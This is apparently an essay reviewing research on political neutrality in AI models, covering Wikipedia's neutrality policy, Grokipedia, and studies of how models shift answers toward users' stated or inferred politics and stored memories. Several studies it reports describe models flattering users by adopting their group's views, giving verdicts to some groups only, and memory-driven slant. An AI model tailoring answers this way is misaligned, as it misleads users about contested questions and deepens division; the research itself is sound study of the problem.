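Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy originally called for text that both supporters and opponents of an idea could accept, with the caveat that some ideologues never would. The current version requires articles to give a fair and proportionate account of all the significant views that reliable sources have published, with as little editorial bias as possible. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two requirements, an impartial tone and due weight.

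Wikipedia keeps its tone neutral largely by attributing opinions to the people who hold them. An editor may not write in Wikipedia's own voice that genocide is evil, but may write that a named person has called it evil. Editors must also attribute factual claims that reliable sources seriously dispute. They state uncontested facts directly, because writing "scientists believe that the Earth is round" would make a settled matter sound open.

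Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Under a rule of thumb that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales offered in 2003, an editor should be able to support a majority view with standard reference works and name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A tiny minority's view belongs at most in a separate article, even if it is true. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't mention modern belief in a flat Earth, which has its own article. Weight includes placement, detail and imagery as well as word count. Two answers couldn't both give due weight if one opened with a long case for expanding car-free streets and the other with a long case against.

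Equal treatment is appropriate only when reputable sources are about evenly divided. Otherwise it creates false balance. Editors can include a fringe theory where it is relevant, but they have to label it as fringe and explain how experts have responded.

A reliable source doesn't have to be impartial. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a government source, which may be biased but is highly reliable on the government's own position. Editors judge reliability case by case. On English Wikipedia, HuffPost counts as reliable except on politics, and Forbes only for articles by its staff.

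### When scholars and the public disagree

Wikipedia's article on Yahweh, the God of the Hebrew Bible, describes him as the head of the pantheon in a polytheistic Israelite religion. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger objects that this is the view of secular professors and that the article ignores serious religious scholars who disagree. Many Jewish and Christian readers presumably disagree too.

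Wikipedia has no formula for due weight, but an idealised version would be

w_k = Σⱼ ρⱼ v_jk / Σⱼ ρⱼ

Here w_k is the share of space given to view k, ρⱼ is the reliability of source j (0 if the source doesn't count), and v_jk is 1 if source j supports view k and 0 otherwise. Population weighting replaces the sources with people and usually gives everyone in the reference population the same ρ. For example, the weighted version of OvertonScore weights each view by how many participants hold it. Both methods therefore depend on first deciding which sources or people count.

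Suppose a user asks whether early Israelite religion was polytheistic, and the assistant has 200 words to cover both sides. Suppose also that 18 of 20 mainstream academic works say it was, 10 of 12 other works, all by religious scholars, say it was not, and 30 percent of the public say in a survey that it was.

| Rule | Words for "polytheistic" | Words for "not polytheistic" |
|---|---|---|
| Source weighting, mainstream academic works only | 180 | 20 |
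| Source weighting, religious scholars included | 125 | 75 |
| Population weighting | 60 | 140 |
| Equal space | 100 | 100 |

Population weighting nearly reverses the emphasis of the first row. Source weighting is easier to justify on a historical question, because few survey respondents have studied the evidence. But the choice of sources still moves 55 words from one side to the other.

If the user asks instead who God is, historians have no special authority. The assistant can separate the two questions by explaining first what historians conclude about early Israel, then what Jews and Christians believe, with attribution.

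The street plan also raises two kinds of question. Research can show how the plan would affect road deaths, so the assistant should weight each estimate by its support in reliable sources. No researcher is an expert on how much cleaner air should matter compared with access for vans. Weighting views on that question by published sources would favour people who publish over those who rarely do, such as plumbers. Survey figures are a better guide to how many people hold each view.

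### How well models apply the rules

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of general-purpose models in *Seeing Like an AI*. They gave ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral Medium and GPT-4 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased, mixed with the editors' corrected versions. The best combination of model and prompt classified 64 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Including the text of the policy made little difference. The models seemed to rely on simple cues such as highly subjective words, which occasionally led them to flag neutral sentences, including one that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

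GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased sentences. It removed 79 percent of the words that editors had removed, but only 37 percent of its removals matched theirs. Yet 147 American crowdworkers judged its versions more neutral about 70 percent of the time. Ordinary readers and experienced editors may therefore have different ideas of neutrality, though GPT-4's many stylistic improvements may also have influenced the crowdworkers.

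Newer models make better use of the rules. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) took 107 disputed sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia editors discuss neutrality, and divided the neutrality policy into more than 100 conditional rules. This table shows how often two models fixed the neutrality problem.

| Model | No rules | All rules | Only the rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
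| DeepSeek-V4 | 32.7% | 63.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |

Even the best method left nearly a third of the violations in place. It also preserved the original content slightly less well, with DeepSeek-V4's score falling from 4.70 to 4.13 out of 5. A language model graded the results, and two human raters who checked 40 cases ranked the methods in the same order.

These experiments concern the wording of short passages. Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly left out due weight, which Johnson and colleagues consider just as important and often much harder to assess. A tester can spot a loaded adjective by reading one sentence, but must also survey the sources to find a missing or underweighted view. A test could classify the views in a fixed set of reliable sources, then measure the total variation distance between the views' shares of those sources and their shares of space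 in the model's answer.

Google researchers have adapted the policy to chatbots. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues trained PaLM 2, now an old model, on 300 human-written answers with neutrality ratings. An automated grader judged 99 percent of the trained model's answers neutral, compared with about 80 percent when the model was only given instructions. But the researchers changed the policy by not ranking scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones and by leaving out topics with a scientific consensus. One answer about the legal drinking age scored 4 out of 5 for giving the main arguments on both sides, although it didn't mention how much support either had. The result shows that a model can learn to present several sides impartially, but it doesn't show whether a model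 can weight them by how much support they have.

Models could also create false balance to please a user who distrusts science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that none of three models did so. When the user was sceptical, the measure of language asserting the scientific consensus roughly tripled in the Llama model and barely changed in the Mistral model. Llama's reaction avoids false balance, but it is still inconsistent if sceptics and other users get different impressions of how strong the consensus is.

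### From a public page to a private answer

A chatbot can easily adopt Wikipedia's rules on attribution and false balance. Proportional space is harder to copy because a chat answer is much shorter than an encyclopedia article. In a 200-word answer, a view that merits 5 percent of the space would get ten words, too few to explain it. The assistant could instead give each significant view a sentence or two and say separately how much support it has.

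Wikipedia's system for correcting mistakes is the part that transfers least well to AI assistants. Everyone who opens the same version of an article sees the same text, and its edit history is public. A reader who objects can start a discussion on the article's talk page, where editors try to reach consensus. Serious conflicts go to an Arbitration Committee run by the community, according to DW. But if Marta's assistant misstates the case for keeping current access, Viktor never sees the error, and correcting it in her chat doesn't correct it in anyone else's.

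This process probably contributes a lot to Wikipedia's neutrality. Johnson and colleagues cite research finding that articles became more moderate as they received more edits, and that politically mixed groups of editors produced better articles. A chatbot's answer usually reaches the user without any such review. In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors report that AI text often violates Wikipedia's content policies, and that they check and extensively revise it before using it.

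An AI company could copy part of Wikipedia's process by publishing standard answers to common contested questions, with their sources and revision history, and inviting objections. It would then have to check that the answers users receive match the published ones in substance.

Even Wikipedia is uniform only within each language. Of its more than 300 language editions, Johnson and colleagues counted 126 with a formal neutrality policy. Editors in different languages interpret neutrality differently and have different sources available. If an assistant used Czech sources when Viktor wrote in Czech and English sources when Marta wrote in English, they could get different answers to the same question. Using one pool of sources for all languages would prevent this, but English sources might then dominate everyone's answers.

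### The dispute over Wikipedia's slant

Sanger drafted Wikipedia's early neutrality policy and thinks its editors have since abandoned it. People with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so in his view a policy that relies on ranking sources already favours some worldviews over others. He says Wikipedia's choices favour a globalist, academic, secular and progressive outlook, citing its early dismissal of the theory that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory. He would attribute every disputed claim, drop the idea of false balance, and normally give competing views equal space.

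Sanger is right that no ranking of sources is neutral. But giving each view equal space requires a similar judgment about how many views there are. If a dispute has two sides, each gets half the space. If one side then divides into three schools that count as separate views, it gets three-quarters, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original question. He also accepts that an encyclopedia can't include every view, so somebody still has to decide which ones are significant.

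Defenders of the current rules say the ranking reflects accuracy. When the New Statesman (2025) asked Wales why editors generally avoid citing the Daily Mail, he replied that it publishes misinformation every day. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* argues that the existing rules already support balanced articles, but that writing them takes research, patience and cooperation. The co-founder in the title is Sanger, whom Wikipedia's community banned in June 2026 for canvassing. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ban followed his appeal to his followers on X to support a project on intellectual diversity. The ban has no bearing on whether his criticism is correct.

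There is some evidence that Wikipedia is slanted. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a 2024 report by David Rozado, which found that Wikipedia has a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment. Johnson and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can confuse unpleasant facts with biased language. For example, an article about a politician convicted of fraud will be negative however fairly editors write it.

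Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues had four language models rate articles about 1,394 politicians on both sites. On average, the models rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7 percent of the Wikipedia articles as biased. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from parties on the economic right, and Wikipedia those from socially liberal parties. The exact figures mean little, since Claude rated 25 percent of all articles neutral and DeepSeek 87 percent, but all four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia.

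Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,022 current and former members of Congress with the politicians' voting records. They used a classifier to estimate whether each biography's author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. On both sites, the author seemed more conservative when the politician's voting record was more conservative, but this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grokipedia's model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. However, the classifier can't distinguish supporting a position from describing it, so some of the difference may come from Grokipedia describing politicians' positions more fully.

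These comparisons can't show how far either encyclopedia is from neutrality because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, no neutral body of text exists to compare them with. They do suggest that replacing human editors with a model doesn't remove slant.

Grokipedia also shows a risk for assistants that weight views by source. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia had largely dropped Wikipedia's restrictions on sources and sometimes cited conversations with the Grok chatbot. According to Koch and Posztos, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. If an assistant counted every page as a separate source, a company could increase the weight of a view by generating thousands of pages supporting it. An assistant therefore has to check whether its sources are independent of one another.

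### Evidence that could decide between the rules

For factual questions, researchers could test the rules on disputes that measurements have since settled, such as whether a city's car-free streets reduced trade in its shops. They would work out the weight each rule would have given each answer before the results came in. If they treated these weights as probabilities, they could calculate a **Brier score**, where lower is better, as B = Σ_k (w_k − o_k)². Here w_k is the weight given to answer k, and o_k is 1 if that answer proved right and 0 otherwise.

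If 90 percent of reliable sources supported one of two answers, source weighting would score 0.02 if those sources were right and 1.62 if they were wrong. Equal space would score 0.5 either way. With these weights, source weighting would do better than equal space on average if the majority of sources were right more than 70 percent of the time. Researchers could run the same test on old opinion polls and on a wider set of sources that includes those Sanger wants to admit.

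To study disagreements about values, researchers could randomly assign people to read answers that weight views by their prominence in sources, by public opinion or equally. They could then ask readers to estimate the support for each view and to explain the opposing case in terms its supporters would accept. A weighting rule that left readers with a more accurate picture of the disagreement would have an advantage.

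Ratings of fairness are harder to interpret, because people may see balance as bias against their own side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), human participants evaluated AI answers. They complained of one-sidedness or imbalance in 60 percent of the feedback on single-sided answers and 45 percent of the feedback on balanced ones. Some complained of false balance instead. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people to choose a weighting rule before they know which views it would favour. Marta and Viktor might agree on a rule then, even if they would disagree about the answer it produced.

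## Should a user's group shape the answer?

An assistant that weights views by public opinion can use the same population for everyone or a different one for each user. With different populations, it could tell Marta what green voters think of the street plan and Viktor what conservatives think. That might seem more pluralistic than giving them both a citywide figure, because it keeps the two groups' views separate instead of averaging them.

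### From any group to the user's own group

The target of distributional pluralism, P(y | x, g), depends on the reference group g, which can be the same for every user. But an assistant might infer from saved conversations that Viktor is a conservative and use conservatives as g without telling him. Then g depends on his inferred identity i, and the target becomes P(y | x, g(i)). Steerable pluralism changes in the same way if the assistant uses i to choose the perspective a, so that M(x, a) becomes M(x, a(i)).

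In both cases, a model could meet the definition of pluralism perfectly and still engage in identity tailoring.

### Giving users their group's majority view

Suppose the council also proposes a charge for driving into the city centre. Half the residents vote green and half vote conservative. Eighty percent of green voters and 20 percent of conservatives support the charge. The assistant gives each user the majority view of their party, so it recommends the charge to every green voter and advises every conservative against it.

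One user in five then gets a view they don't hold. Users from different parties also always get opposite answers, although many of them agree. If we pick a green voter and a conservative at random, the chance that both support the charge is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance that both oppose it is 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16, so 32 percent of these pairs agree. Yet an auditor who pooled the answers to all users would find that half favoured the charge, the same share as in the city.

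This table compares the majority rule with two kinds of random recommendation. As in the earlier example of distributional pluralism, it assumes that when people hear a view they disagree with, 10 percent of them adopt it.

| How the assistant chooses its recommendation | Users who hear their own view | Mixed pairs who get the same answer | Later support among greens and conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
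| Majority view of the user's party | 80% | 0% | 82% and 18% |
| At random, in proportion to opinion in the user's party | 68% | 32% | 80% and 20% |
| At random, in proportion to opinion in the city | 50% | 50% | 77% and 23% |

The majority rule agrees with users most often and is the only one of the three that pushes the parties further apart. It also depends on identifying each user's party correctly. If the assistant does so with probability q, the share of users who hear their own view is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). With q = 0.75, that is 65 percent.

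### A perfect match that reverses both groups

Pooled figures can hide even larger errors. If the groups don't overlap and together include everyone, opinion in the whole population is the weighted average of opinion in the groups:

P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g · P_H(y | x, g)

Here w_g is group g's share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two equal groups, in which 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second choose option A. A model reverses these preferences, choosing A 20 percent of the time for the first group and 80 percent for the second. Overall, the model and the people both choose A half the time, so the total variation distance between them is zero, but within each group the distance is 0.6. In the city, such a model would portray green voters as opponents of the charge and conservatives as its supporters, yet it would get a perfect score on a citywide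 test.

An auditor needs separate data on each group, but the assistant doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. Wu and Bodhwani think group labels are most defensible for defining and auditing a reference population, and warn against assuming that a group has one canonical viewpoint.

Smaller groups don't solve the problem. Viktor is a conservative, a plumber and a driver, so a developer has to decide which group counts. Combining the groups leaves little data, because a survey of 1,000 residents might include only 20 conservative tradespeople. If 80 percent of those 20 oppose the charge, the standard error is √(0.8 · 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 60 percent to nearly 100.

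### What happens when users name their politics

Models shift their answers toward a user's stated politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put political survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected 30,990 responses. The questions and answer options stayed the same, but some prompts opened with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," some had the same opening from a progressive Democrat, and some had no introduction.

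The main analysis used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. For each question, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to determine which party's answers were closer to a model's answer. In a follow-up on 30 of the questions, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model expects the asker to want the Democratic answer (average) |
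|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction cut the share of Democrat-leaning answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. An introduction from a university researcher changed the share by no more than 5 points, so the shift came from the politics of the introduction and not from its presence.

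The conservative introduction moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. The models already gave Democrat-leaning answers to about three-quarters of the questions, so they had much less room to move left. This could explain the difference without the models favouring conservatives. Törnberg and Schimmel prefer this explanation, and report that the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right (r = 0.80, though with only six models).

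The last column of the table suggests that a model may make assumptions about users even when it has no information about them. When the researchers asked who the user probably was, 94 percent of responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. Deleting a user's profile might therefore leave the assistant with a default picture of the user.

The models may have been following instructions, because "As a conservative Republican" sounds a little like a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. They argue that it can't explain all of it, since models committed to left-wing answers should then have resisted the instruction most. But if every model simply switched to typical conservative answers, those that started furthest left would also have moved furthest, so the correlation fits both explanations.

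The choice between them matters less for consistency across users. In the sentence, the user asks for the model's own view, and the task would be the same if the user's party were removed. The party therefore counts as part of the user's identity under the test for stated requests, and it shouldn't change the substance of the answer.

### The Brazilian experiment

In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) at the University of Campinas tested 21 models on 56 pairs of statements about Brazilian politics, with one left-wing and one right-wing statement in each pair. The system prompt was either empty or said that the user identified with the political left or right, with no wording that resembled a request. The models rated each statement from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree").

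If Rᵢ and Lᵢ are a model's average ratings of the right-wing and left-wing statements in pair i, its ideological position over N pairs is

I = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Lᵢ)

This runs from −4 on the left to +4 on the right. The "chameleon index" adds up how far the position moves for each kind of user:

C = |I_left − I_none| + |I_right − I_none|

For example, a model that scores −0.5 with no information about the user, −1.5 for a left-wing user and +1.0 for a right-wing user has an index of 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, out of a maximum of 8.

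Across 47,376 responses, all 21 models moved toward the user's side. Most leaned left when they had no information about the user and right when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions. Larger models were not clearly better or worse. Soares and colleagues warn that the statements, which were written by language models, may not be equally persuasive on both sides, so the shifts are more informative than the starting positions.

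A low index isn't always a good sign. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the lowest indexes, but it agreed with more than 90 percent of the statements regardless of who the user was. A model that agrees equally with both statements in every pair has a position of zero for all users, so it looks consistent even though it contradicts itself.

### Group profiles without a stated opinion

A multiple-choice answer reveals little about how a model would argue. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, 13 models instead wrote commentaries of up to 200 words on 450 invented news items, each based on a policy dilemma and containing evidence for both sides. A model might also receive a profile of one of nine American political groups, a first-person opinion, or both. A panel of three models, including two of the 13 tested, scored each commentary from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

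The profile alone shifted all 13 models toward the position they associated with the group. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The most stable model, Mistral Small 3.2, had a total range of 4 points. Models that responded more to profiles tended to respond less to stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). A developer who tested only for agreement with stated opinions could therefore approve a model that relies heavily on group stereotypes.

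The judges also recorded signs of bias in the commentaries.

| What the model received | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| News item only | 18% | 9% |
| Profile | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Profile and opinion | 49% | 39% |

Tailoring is harder to notice when it is based on a user's profile than when it follows an opinion the user has stated. Viktor may suspect flattery if he argues against the charge and the assistant agrees, but he has little reason to if he only asks about the charge and gets a fairly balanced commentary that leans his way.

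The system prompt described the user's background and instructed the model not to mention the user's persona or social category, so the experiment doesn't show that models hide their tailoring unprompted. The judges' scores are also approximate. Their correlation with human ratings was a moderate 0.63 on 100 responses to prompts that combined a profile and an opinion.

### Clues from food and hobbies

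A model can assign users to a group even when they don't name one. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three small open models. The simulated users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them stereotypically associated with a particular age, gender, race or social class.

The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model associated with the user. In conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma 2 9B indicated an Asian user 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent in neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and 0 percent.

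When a user asked about these inferences directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 percent of conversations. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about visiting a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. An assistant's answer to "What do you know about me?" is therefore weak evidence of what influences its other answers.

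Some inferences overrode what users had said about themselves. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with a different gender, the probe showed Llama assigning the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by shifting the model's internal activity toward the stated identity. When users had stated no identity, shifting it toward "no information" generally failed, and the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

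The experiment covered demographic groups, not politics, and used small models. It shows that ordinary remarks can lead a model to infer a user's identity, but not that this inference changes the model's answers about abortion or taxes.

### Does group context make advice more relevant?

The main defence of using group context is that people's circumstances and traditions differ, and advice that ignores them can be useless. A Muslim family planning a funeral may need different information from an atheist family, and may expect an assistant that knows their religion to use it. Neplenbroek and colleagues accept that inferring a user's identity can benefit the user, for instance by adapting answers to their culture, but want assistants to disclose the inference and let users control it. In the driving charge example, the majority view of a user's party matched the user's own view 80 percent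 of the time, while a recommendation based on citywide opinion matched it 50 percent of the time.

On a contested question, though, agreement is a poor measure of relevance. The views of most conservatives are evidence of what Viktor already believes, but they don't help him judge whether the charge would reduce traffic or decide how to weigh cleaner air against the cost of driving to his customers.

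His van is relevant because he would have to pay the charge. But party is a poor predictor of who drives a van, and the assistant can tell everyone what the charge would cost a van driver. A green voter with a van would then also get that information, which an answer written for green voters might leave out.

A developer could test the defence by asking the same question as four different users: a conservative with a van, a conservative without one, a green voter with a van and a green voter without one. If the assistant is responding to practical needs, its answer should depend on whether the user has a van, not on their politics.

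Existing results already allow a related test. If a group label is useful only as a clue to a person's views, it should stop mattering once the person has stated those views. For a user with stated view v, the substance s of the answer should satisfy

P(s | v, g) = P(s | v)

Some models can give more weight to a user's group than to the opinion the user expresses. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* found that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points, when a user whose profile said "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-wing opinion. These are extreme cases. Almost all the models usually followed the opinion, and the judges agreed less often when a model had received both a profile and an opinion. But in these two cases, the group label made the answer less relevant to the person who asked.

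Practical advice can also be worse for some groups. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a finding by Kantharuban and colleagues that chatbots' recommendations of neighbourhoods and colleges were a poorer match for where people actually live and study when users were Black than when they were white.

The defence is therefore much stronger for funerals than for the driving charge. Even with the funeral, the assistant could ask which tradition the family follows. Asking would also give the right result for people whom group averages misdescribe.

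### From prompted experiments to ordinary use

These experiments show what models can do when a prompt contains a clue about identity, but not how often they do it in everyday conversations. The figures could be too high or too low as estimates of that rate.

These figures could be too high because the political experiments placed a clear label or profile next to the question, whereas a real user's politics may be scattered across months of chats about other things. Both Törnberg and Schimmel and the Campinas group also made the models choose from fixed options, but in ordinary use an assistant can describe several views or decline to take a side. Both groups accessed the models through programming interfaces, without the instructions and memory that a finished chatbot adds.

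These figures could be too low because the conversations were short. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that the median rate of sycophancy across 13 models was 50 percent when users asked for an opinion directly and 79 percent when they argued for one. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 8 percent in both cases, so the increase isn't inevitable.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* comes closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed their views in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The systems handled abortion differently. GPT-5.5 gave users on both sides a position like their own, and Gemma 4 refused to take one with anybody. Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives, and it did so on gun control too, which the users hadn't mentioned before. Claude Opus 4.8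 took a position 35 percent of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. Its answers didn't move toward those users' views, but giving a verdict to one group and withholding it from another is still inconsistent.

All six systems adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, but five did not adapt to any user's opinions on climate change and Nazism. So the systems can detect a user's preference without following it, and developers could probably get them to do the same on contested questions.

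None of this research measured what tailored answers do to the people who read them. According to *Yapay zeka modelleri kullanıcıların siyasi görüşlerine göre yanıtlarını değiştirebiliyor* (Yıldırım, 2026), a Turkish news report on the Campinas experiment, Törnberg cautioned against assuming that chatbots always increase polarisation, since they may sometimes help users consider other perspectives. Researchers could test these effects by randomly giving people either tailored or shared answers for several months, then comparing their opinions and how accurately they describe the other side.

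To measure how much tailoring occurs, a developer could recruit volunteers with real accounts and put the same contested questions to the assistant in three ways: with each volunteer's own profile, with no profile, and with the profile of another consenting volunteer. Graders who didn't know which profile the assistant had used would record the facts, the views, the space given to each view and any recommendation. The amount of tailoring would be

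T = average D(i, i′) − average D(i, i)

where D(i, i′) is the distance between answers given with two different profiles, and D(i, i) is the distance between repeated answers with the same profile. If different profiles produced an average distance of 0.30 and repeats produced 0.12, T would be 0.18. A value near zero across many questions would mean that tailoring is rare in practice, whatever models do when a prompt names the user's party. Outside researchers have made a start by auditing real accounts, but only the developers can run the full experiment at scale.

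## Does memory of past conversations tilt political answers?

Few people state their political views before asking a chatbot about the news. Viktor wouldn't, but last spring he asked his assistant to help him write a letter opposing a new cycle lane, and he often complains to it about parking his van. If the assistant stores these details, they could affect its answer when he asks about the driving charge months later.

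### How an assistant remembers

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) divides a memory system into three steps. The system extracts short pieces of text from a conversation, retrieves the ones that seem relevant when the same user starts a new conversation, and inserts them into the prompt. The model doesn't change, but it receives the notes about Viktor along with his question, much as if he had typed them.

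According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's original memory, launched in April 2024, saved notes during a conversation, usually when a user asked it to remember something, such as an upcoming trip to Singapore. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. In June 2026, it began basing the whole memory system on this process, which combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. For example, it updates a note about an upcoming trip once the trip is over. The rollout began with paying users in the United States, and OpenAI planned to include free users within weeks.

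*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, before the June change. The system had created 96 percent of them without being asked. About half contained psychological insights about the user, and 84 percent were based on what the user had said. Other assistants can use data from outside their conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that Google's Gemini can use a person's search history and that Meta's assistant can use their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

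Companies publish little about how they tell a model to use its notes, but researchers' prompts give some idea of the options. One prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) supplies the 20 memories most similar to the question. It allows the model to personalise the framing and examples even in factual answers whose core is the same for everyone. A more aggressive prompt also tells the model to tailor the emphasis, which would change the substance of an answer about the driving charge.

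OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. These criteria don't test whether an answer stays the same when memory shouldn't affect it.

Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and tell it which topics to bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes another feature, which lists the information used to personalise an answer. People can also turn memory off in the settings or open a Temporary Chat, which neither uses nor creates memories, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. OpenAI says that removing a single fact requires deleting the saved memory, the chat where the user first mentioned the fact, and any other copies in the summary, archived chats, files or connected apps.

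These controls show Viktor what the assistant used, but not what difference it made. If he sees "drives a van" listed under an answer about the charge, he still doesn't know what the answer would have been without that detail.

### The Princeton audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy measured that difference in real accounts just before the 2026 US midterm elections. Between 31 October and 3 November, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts. The participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT, so any information ChatGPT had about their politics came from earlier use.

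Political scientists chose the questions. Some were about Senate candidates' positions, for example on corporate corruption, and others were about local election news or the effects of tariffs. Some were requests for voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received all four answers together in random order, without being told which had used memory.

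The repeated answers show how much the slant varies by chance. Suppose that every answer to a question scores either −1 or +1, with equal probability, whether or not memory is on. One answer with memory and one without will then differ by 1 point on average, even though memory has no effect. Two answers without memory will also differ by 1 point on average, so subtracting the second gap from the first gives the correct result, which is zero. If P₁ and P₂ are the scores with memory and T₁ and T₂ the scores without it, the effect is roughly

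E = ¼ (|P₁ − T₁| + |P₁ − T₂| + |P₂ − T₁| + |P₂ − T₂|) − |T₁ − T₂|

E averaged 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (p < 0.001). Each comparison stays within one account, so differences between users, such as the state they live in, don't distort it.

But E doesn't measure direction. If answers always scored 0 without memory and scored −1 or +1 equally often with it, E would be 1 even though the average score would still be 0. The researchers also measured how far memory moved answers toward the participant's own party. The average shift was 0.10 standard deviations (p < 0.05). If the shift was equally large for both parties, memory moved a Democrat's and a Republican's answers about 0.2 standard deviations apart.

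The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both answers came with memory on, but if memory made no difference, both would still fall in that group by chance a quarter of the time.

The slant seems to have come mostly from emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to audit findings quoted in Nieman Lab (Tameez, 2026).

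Individual answers sometimes moved much further than the average. When a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's Senate race, the answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug prices got an answer that scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Chance could account for much of the movement in any single case.

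The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. The effect is also small, and much less dramatic than the reversals in single-prompt experiments where users name their party, although the measures aren't directly comparable. The evidence that memory shifts answers toward the user's own side is weaker than the evidence that it changes their slant at all. The audit covers one product over four days and didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

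The effect might still be larger than average for some people. If memory shifted one answer in ten by a full standard deviation and left the others unchanged, the average would also be 0.10. Even with memory off, the model can often see a user's name, approximate location and usage data. If ChatGPT also tailors answers to those details, the comparison would not measure that effect.

### When memory makes a model more agreeable

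The Princeton researchers cite Chang and Chen (2026), who found that personalisation can affect a chatbot's responses even when the responses don't mention it. Controlled experiments help explain when this happens.

Jain and colleagues collected about two weeks of real conversations between 38 American students and GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 messages per student. They then asked five models for advice about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered without any context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile distilled from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

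| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
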